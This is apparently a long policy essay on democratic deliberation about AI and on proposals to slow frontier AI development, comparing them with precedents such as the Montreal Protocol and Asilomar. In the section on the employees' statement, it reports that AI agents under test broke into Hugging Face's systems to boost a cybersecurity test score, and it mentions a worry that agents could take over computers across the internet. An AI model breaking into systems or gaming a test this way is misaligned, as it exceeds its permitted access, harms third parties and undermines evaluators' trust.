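A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is keeping to an agreed pace, and that an evaluator would always confirm this if it were true. If the rival also thinks that a friendly evaluator would clear a cheating company 90% of the time, a clean report raises its confidence only to:

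0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

If it thinks an independent witness would clear a cheat only 20% of the time, the same report raises its confidence to 83%.

However, ordinary citizens can't tell by themselves whether a company has exceeded a limit on training. They would rely on technical inspectors, and only companies and governments can let inspectors into data centres. Members might also come under pressure from their own governments, especially in countries that punish dissent.

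*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but should not normally have to diagnose an urgent technical incident. This is a sensible division of labour. For the pace of AI, it could mean that citizens set the acceptable level of risk and oversee the inspectors who do the measuring.

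A global assembly would also need somewhere to send its conclusions. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include community assemblies and global deliberation in international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next United Nations dialogue on the subject.

### Asking the public through chatbots

Landemore would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one, but fears that AI may advance too quickly for that. Her August 2026 essay therefore proposes starting with the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. Their makers could ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it.

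Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that keeps regional differences visible. People would then discuss and revise the draft in live online groups with AI facilitators. Over several years, local and national assemblies would examine the main issues, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the draft. If AI advanced too fast for the later stages, people would still have the draft.

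Companies have already tried parts of this on a smaller scale. Landemore describes the following experiments.

| Year | Organizer | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups |
| 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Supplied principles for training an AI model |
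| 2023 | OpenAI | 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Built prototypes for collecting public input |
| 2023 and 2024 | Meta | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Discussed chatbots' transparency, cultural sensitivity and data retention |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for |

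The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, takes a similar approach but tries to connect each consultation to someone who can act on it. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* identifies those people as AI developers, their suppliers and investors, and policymakers. The project began with "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public discussed their hopes and fears about AI. One, held with OpenAI, included a survey of 1,000 Americans. According to Tang, the main message was that people did not want OpenAI to adjust a single system for everyone without explanation.

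The project's later Global Dialogues are recurring online consultations in which about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer open questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. In the 2025 rounds, participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than the companies that made them. Repeated consultations can show how opinions change, but they can't reach people who are offline.

A very large consultation has the same problem. Interviews with 81,000 Claude users can reveal a lot about those users but almost nothing about people who avoid AI. Landemore accepts that a draft based on such input would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. This is only partly reassuring, because those corrections often took more than a century.

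### What AI adds to a discussion

Consulting so many people would be impossible without AI to read their answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI could make deliberation more representative by extending small-group discussion beyond the tens or hundreds of people who usually take part.

The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on political questions. An AI system then drafted a statement for each group and revised it in response to the group's criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Preference is a fairly weak test, however, because people may like a statement that avoids the most difficult disagreements.

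Landemore cites a more recent investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. Such a model might skew a summary of the world's opinions towards its own.

Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which could leave a record of the positions raised and abandoned. But a few companies would control all of the models, and models trained on similar data might have similar biases. Letting participants accept or reject the summary of their views, as in the Habermas experiment, would be a more direct check.

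Some people would go further and replace participants with AI simulations of them. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues criticize this proposal in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Simulations might predict public opinion quite well, but nobody would have changed their mind or agreed to anything. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) instead ask how technology could strengthen people's own ability to deliberate.

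### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Another approach is to bring together organizations that normally oppose one another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, did this in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026, and published the resulting declaration in March. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions, progressive campaigners and AI experts among those involved.

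The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) rejects what it calls a "race to replace", in which AI replaces humans first as creators, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions. It warns that this would concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. The dangers it lists include threats to national security, privacy, childhood, family and faith.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaign's website, listed 908 people and 313 organizations as signatories by July. They included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) also names the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive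 Democrats of America.

This is a clear example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. A teachers' union can sign to protect jobs and a church to protect family life. But the meeting was private, and its participants were there to represent causes and were not a random sample of the public. Their agreement is good evidence that opponents can share a position on AI, but much weaker evidence of what most people want, or of what the signatories would do if protecting jobs conflicted with national security.

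### How organizers can influence the result

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports on a February survey of 1,004 likely US voters. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements, a format that can produce large majorities without showing what people would give up to get what they want.

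*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but each poll worded the question differently. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap, because random error in a sample of 1,000 people is usually about three percentage points either way. All five polls found a majority, so the finding that most Americans hold this view is more convincing than any single percentage.

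The organizers of an assembly have even more influence, because they choose the question, the experts and often the options. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions for AI systems from a pool that included proposals from AI companies. Whoever filled that pool would determine much of the outcome.

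Organizers can also affect the result by choosing the order of votes. Suppose an assembly has three members with the same circular preferences as the groups in the earlier example, so majorities prefer racing to pacing, pacing to stopping, and stopping to racing. The assembly votes between two policies, then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
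| Race or pace | Race | Race or stop | Stop |
| Pace or stop | Pace | Pace or race | Race |
| Stop or race | Stop | Stop or pace | Pace |

The policy left out of the first vote always wins. A chair who knew the members' preferences could therefore get any of the three results with a vote that looked fair.

Discussion can sometimes remove the problem. The member who feared a rival country's victory might rank pacing above racing if they became convinced, through reliable inspections, that the rival would keep to the same pace. Pacing would then beat each of the other policies by two votes to one, whatever the order of voting. But discussion might also reveal new disagreements, so organizers can't count on it to produce a clear majority.

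### Whether anyone has acted on the results

Taiwan's law is the clearest case of a government acting on a public deliberation about AI. Companies have made smaller changes. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, decided which suggestions to accept, and revised parts of the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour.

Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles it collected in 2023, and found it less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own principles. But a small internal team, with input from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the model's new constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, says the programme never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought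 in AI governance* also calls the companies' experiments promising but constrained.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how much power a public process has. The scale would help distinguish a company that only asks for opinions from one that commits in advance to follow the answer.

Landemore does not expect a global AI constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She suggests countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. Other governments and companies would have to impose those penalties, and the United States, home to several leading AI companies, would be among the hardest to punish.

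A Japanese party founded in 2025 by the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno has tried to give citizens' ideas a more direct route into law. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how ideas with enough public support become official proposals, which the party's lawmakers may then submit to the national legislature. In February 2026 the party won eleven lower-house seats with just under 7% of the vote. Its bills often deal with minor matters that few people oppose, such as offering the HPV vaccine to men. But unlike members of a citizens' assembly, its lawmakers can introduce bills themselves, and voters can remove them at the next election.

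## What earlier shared goals achieved

A global constitution for AI that no court could enforce would have to work by changing what governments and companies choose to do. Earlier shared goals give some idea of how often that happens, but it is hard to tell what people would have done anyway. Internet access, for example, would have spread after 2015 even if governments had not agreed that it should.

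### The Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015, the UN General Assembly adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. They contain 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. The goals are not legally binding, and governments report on their own progress voluntarily.

A team of 61 scholars later examined the goals' political effects. They started from more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021, and analysed hundreds of them in depth. They looked for changes in how people talked about policy, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as a new government office. They would call the effect transformative only if all three kinds of change appeared throughout a political system.

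They found that the goals had mostly changed how people talked. By then, 176 countries had presented reviews of their progress at the UN, and ministers, companies and campaigners regularly used the language of the goals. But there was little sign that governments had moved money or passed stricter laws because of them. Four years after the goals were in place, South Africa adopted an energy plan in which coal would still supply 59% of its electricity in 2030. Paraguay had written its national development plan a year before the goals existed and never merged the two.

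Diplomats deliberately worded the goals loosely, so each government could focus on the ones that matched its existing policies. Some goals also conflict, since economic growth can make environmental targets harder to reach. The UN forum that reviews progress has a broad mandate and few resources.

The reviewers did find some practical effects. The Netherlands and Germany changed how their ministries coordinate, and civil society groups used the goals to hold governments to account. The review covers only the first few years, and changes in language may come before changes in policy. But many of the studies assumed that any step in the right direction after 2015 was a result of the goals, which would tend to exaggerate the goals' influence. This makes the weak result more convincing.

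*The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (United Nations, 2026) assesses the 139 targets that have enough data. Of these, 36% were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were moving too slowly, and 15% had fallen below their 2015 level. The gains include safely managed drinking water for nearly a billion more people and a rise in internet access from 40% to 74% of the world's population. However, foreign aid, which the goals depend on in the poorest countries, fell by a record 23% in 2025. A separate assessment by the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), is more pessimistic about the deadline and projects that the world will meet only 16% of the targets by 2030.

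These figures measure the state of the world, not the effect of the goals. A target can be met because of cheap mobile phones or missed because of a war.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a much narrower problem. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists showed that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays by 1978, which was easy because a simple pump could do the same job. Industry blocked a 1980 proposal by the US environmental regulator to freeze other uses.

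The original text of the treaty, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990), required each industrialized country to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The limits applied to a total in which each chemical was weighted by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could choose which ones to cut first. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person could delay these limits by ten years.

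Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they planned to extend the ban to products containing CFCs. The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members. From 1993, members could no longer subtract these exports when calculating their own consumption, so a member that produced 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-member had to count 100 tonnes instead of 70. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

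Funding made it easier for poorer countries to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol only promised to help arrange aid for them, but in 1990 its members created a fund to pay for these countries to switch to other chemicals. The fund still operates, and according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money.

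A simple example shows how the trade measures and the payments worked together. Suppose joining would cost a country $10 million a year, and it earns $30 million a year from the kinds of trade that members refuse to do with outsiders. If a share x of its trading partners have joined, it loses $30x million a year by staying out, so each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The country does better to join once x is above one-third, or above one-fifth if the fund pays $4 million of its yearly cost.

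India followed roughly this pattern. It had planned to expand its use of CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members offered to help pay for the switch away from CFCs.

The members also agreed on a way to tighten the limits. Expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. If the members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of their CFC consumption could order deeper cuts, which would bind even the countries that voted against them. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50% cut into a ban and added more chemicals.

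### Whether the treaty was easy

A common explanation for this success is that industry already had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified the leading alternative by 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. If companies were ready to switch, the treaty may have done little more than confirm their plans.

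Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. The counts were low and flat before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards. Patents mentioning the substitutes increased by about 400%, and articles by about 500%, relative to those mentioning other industrial chemicals that have similar uses but do not affect ozone. A second method, which compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of other chemicals, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

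Patents rose gradually over several years after the treaty was signed. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable, patents should have jumped immediately. Dugoua argues that the rise was gradual because chemists had known about the substitutes on paper for decades, but manufacturers still had to test whether they were toxic, produce them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. Several manufacturers had dropped this work around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and thought regulation was unlikely.

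The treaty may not have been the only cause of the surge that followed it. Scientists firmly linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole in March 1988, six months after the signing, which could have led companies to expect strict national laws. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for chemicals that consumers never encounter, which counts against consumer pressure as the cause but not against the expectation of new laws.

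If Dugoua is right, a modest first step can make a larger one possible. Suppose that avoiding a kilogram of CFCs is worth $5 to a country, and that the easy half of its cuts costs $3 per kilogram and the hard half $8. The country will agree to halve its consumption but not to end it. If the first cut leads companies to do research that lowers the cost of the hard half to $4, the country will then accept a complete ban.

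### The treaty's results

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and every country has ratified the treaty. The 2026 ozone hole was still the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes this to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as common as they were in 2000.

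The treaty still exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues put typical leakage at 3.6% and report that production is rising. They estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and the tropics by about seven years.

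Countries have also cheated, or at least failed to stop companies from cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for years, although official figures showed almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A similar mismatch now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas the treaty also covers. In November 2026, members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

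### What AI lacks

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, but AI has no equivalent unit of measurement. Governments can measure computing power, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount, and the danger of a system also depends on how people use it.

Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute. Manufacturers could give up CFCs and keep selling refrigerators, but nobody yet knows how to build a system with all the commercial and military uses of frontier AI and none of its dangers. Safety research might eventually produce something close to that, and Dugoua's findings suggest that a credible limit could encourage companies to fund the research.

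Trade measures are more promising because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the United States has used its chip export controls mainly to keep China behind. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions worked as an incentive partly because a country could escape them by joining or by meeting the same limits. China cannot similarly earn access to American chips by making its AI safer. Strong trade measures would also be hard to use against the United States or China, because most countries need their markets.

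AI also differs from CFCs in speed. A factory that secretly made CFCs for five years delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, and instruments in other countries could detect the emissions. A developer that secretly broke a limit on AI for one year might gain an irreversible lead and leave nothing in the air to measure. A review every four years would also be far too slow for AI.

### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

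Scientists have sometimes paused research without a treaty. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. One of them, Paul Berg, postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments.

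About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to avoid a few experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep its funding. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

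As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. They shared a goal, since none of them wanted to release a new disease, and most preferred their own rules to ones written by politicians. But they also gave up very little. The pause lasted only months, hardly any companies worked in the field yet, and a scientist who broke it might have published first but lost their funding and reputation.

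Restraint failed where the technology had military value. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was by then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, a legally binding treaty that took effect in 1975, banned such weapons but had no inspectors, and the programme continued for years afterwards.

In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned human reproductive cloning, the use of the technique to create a baby. In 2005, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Some people have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has produced credible evidence.

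Human cloning also offered little to gain. A cloned baby would take as long to grow up as any other, so it would give a country or company no advantage, and most infertile couples have better options. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and similar odds in humans would mean many miscarriages and probably some very sick children.

Laws and moral disgust have probably mattered as well. Companies clone horses and cattle, and some people pay tens of thousands of dollars for a copy of a dead pet. At least a few grieving parents would presumably pay for a copy of a child if a clinic offered one. Some scientists are also willing to defy their colleagues. In 2018, He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and a court later sent him to prison.

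Scientists have been less restrained about uses of cloning that they consider valuable. In 2013, a team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, a practice that is legal in some countries and illegal in others. The ban that has held almost everywhere is on cloning to produce a baby, which hardly anyone needs.

In both cases, the goal was widely shared and the reward for acting against it was small, so the cases cannot show how well the shared goal would have worked on its own. The Soviet weapons programme suggests that a shared goal would not have been enough against a large reward. The two cases are therefore weak precedents for frontier AI, where companies and governments expect the reward to be enormous.

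### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at the same conference centre and produced 23 principles for AI. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, should be avoided. According to the principles, which the California Legislature's *CA ACR96* reproduces, AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible" and its economic gains should benefit all of humanity.

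The Future of Life Institute (2018), which organized the meeting, reported endorsements from research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI.

Five years later, these companies were in an open race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to bring out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories. In 2023, Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and also founded a new AI company, xAI. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive explained the change in a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI.

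Some of the companies' actions did fit the principles. DeepMind, for example, gave scientists free access to its predictions of the structures of about 200 million proteins. There is no way to tell whether the principles influenced that decision.

It is also hard to show that any company broke the principles, because they do not specify how fast is too fast, which safety tests a developer should run, or how much of its profit it should share. A company could race as hard as it liked and still say, perhaps sincerely, that it was not cutting corners.

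In August 2018, California's legislature unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles. In 2024, it passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, but the governor vetoed the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, although research leaders from all three had endorsed the principles.

### Which goals bind

| Shared goal | Clear limit | Can outsiders check? | Penalty for breaking it | Gain from breaking it |
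|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Development Goals | For some targets | Mostly, through statistics | None | Money for other priorities |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Lost trade | Moderate, and falling as substitutes improved |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Yes | Partly | Lost funding and reputation | A few months' lead |
| Ban on biological weapons | Yes | No | Only if caught | Possible military advantage |
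| Ban on cloning babies | Yes | Partly | Prison in many countries | Small |
| Asilomar AI Principles | No | No | None | Very large |

People, including the fishers in Alanya, kept to a shared goal when others could tell whether they were doing so and when they stood to lose more than they gained by breaking it. A clear target is not enough, since many of the Sustainable Development Goals have one, and neither is a legal obligation, as the Soviet weapons programme showed. Breaking a goal can bring more loss than gain because the penalties are heavy or because there is little to gain, but only penalties are much help with AI.

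The economist Scott Barrett similarly argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. If it punishes only members that miss their targets, countries can avoid the punishment by staying out. Barrett doubts that countries would carry out trade restrictions severe enough to enforce a single climate treaty, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. For AI, this would favour several narrow agreements, each with its own way of checking compliance, over a single promise to develop the technology safely.

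Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and people who write about AI tend to choose famous ones. Far fewer of them mention the 20 biodiversity targets that governments set in 2010, none of which the world had fully met by the 2020 deadline. Suppose 10 out of 100 shared goals succeed, and writers remember nine of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures. A third of the goals they remember will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten. Writers may also miss some successes, because when people quietly decide not to build something, there is often nothing to remember.

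## Steps proposed and taken to slow and supervise AI development

Most plans for slowing AI proposed by companies and researchers in 2026 begin with narrow measures, much as Barrett recommends for the climate. Their supporters hope each measure will make a larger one possible. For example, a company is more likely to accept a limit on its own training if outsiders can already confirm what its rivals are doing.

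| Step | What it requires | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Prompt reports of incidents and of how fast AI is improving | Companies and governments can respond to the same dangers |
| Outside evaluators | Access to models, staff and records, and independence from the company | Rivals and the public can believe a company's claims |
| Common limits | A limit that people can measure, and legal permission for competitors to agree on it | A company can slow down without falling behind the others |
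| Verification | Records of advanced chips and inspections of data centres | Parties that distrust one another can rely on the limits |
| International pacing | An agreement that includes the United States and China, with penalties for breaking it | A country can slow down without losing its position |

Domestic regulation and an international agreement can come in either order. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a plan in which an international agreement came before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to regulate domestically first. Skipping verification is riskier than changing the order, because a limit that nobody can check favours whoever is most willing to cheat.

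### The employees' statement

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare.

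The *Pacing the Frontier* statement appeared in July, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed it. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Their one request was that the US government back international work on the technical and political tools that pacing would need.

The open letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) describes its language as careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped people with different views sign, but it also means they may disagree about when to use the tools.

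John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would give companies in a stag hunt some of the reassurance they need. But the signatories spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers to anything, and they were a small, self-selected minority of the companies' staff.

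### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

In his September essay, Amodei gave the recent acceleration in AI progress and the Hugging Face breach as his two reasons for slowing down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Training would continue under this plan, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

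By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it had an interest in rapid growth.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. This promise was more specific than any in the Asilomar AI Principles, which Hassabis and Musk had endorsed before their companies began racing. Most of what the rivals endorsed was still a general direction.

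### Outside evaluators

Amodei proposed giving evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

Amodei compares the AI evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the law requires those supervisors and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay AI evaluators. If Anthropic's investors fund salaries like those of its engineers, the evaluators will depend on the company they are judging. If the salaries are much lower, the best evaluators may hope Anthropic will hire them. Karpf sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron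 before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

An assessment by METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives some support to both sides. In November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers speed up.

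Karpf complains more broadly that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. This is a good reason not to let the company write or enforce the rules, but a weaker reason to reject the proposals, since a regulator could hold Anthropic to a rule whatever its motives for proposing it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, criticizes Amodei's plan as too weak but supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

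### What Anthropic did

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The delay was partly to protect the company's model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

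In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model to help build more capable ones.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay (Reuters, cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). This suggests that a company can slow down a little without frightening its shareholders, though it doesn't show that the delay did the company no harm.

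### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They use a computer model of AI research in which AI systems do a growing share of the work, speeding up the creation of their successors. They estimate a policy's effect by comparing when certain milestones arrive with and without it. They report medians because the possible results vary widely.

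The delay has such a small effect in the model because only pretraining stops. Researchers can keep improving their methods and their existing AI models, then apply what they learn when pretraining starts. A postponement of two to three days is about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay, so the company would make up nearly all of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

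Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect because the delay repeats. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He described this as a way to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
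|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for waits of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for waits of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The figures in the last column come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm that model. They explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

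If each new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one, researchers who wait 60 days to use it complete 60 days' worth of work at the old speed, when they could have completed 72. They then need 10 days at the new speed to catch up. Over 12 such models in a row, they lose 120 days, compared with 28 if each wait is 14 days. The 120-day loss would be greater if new models arrived less than 60 days apart, because researchers would then be working with a model several versions old.

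Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50 km/h. After the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

The estimates depend on assumptions about a kind of AI research that has not happened yet, so they are much better for comparing policies than for predicting dates. They also measure only how long capabilities take to arrive, and six weeks of security work could be worth far more than three days if it prevented someone from stealing the model. But the estimates are strong evidence against judging a pause by its length alone, since the work that continues during it can matter more.

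### Choosing a common limit

AI companies may need the government's help to agree on a shared limit, because competitors that jointly restrict their output can break antitrust law. Altman said in September that OpenAI could begin working on safety without waiting for an exemption.

A good limit on AI development is easy to measure and hard to evade. Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved enough. This targets the danger directly, but someone has to judge whether a model is safe, and the science of doing so is immature. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure that more easily, but a cap would also restrict some harmless work.

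Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

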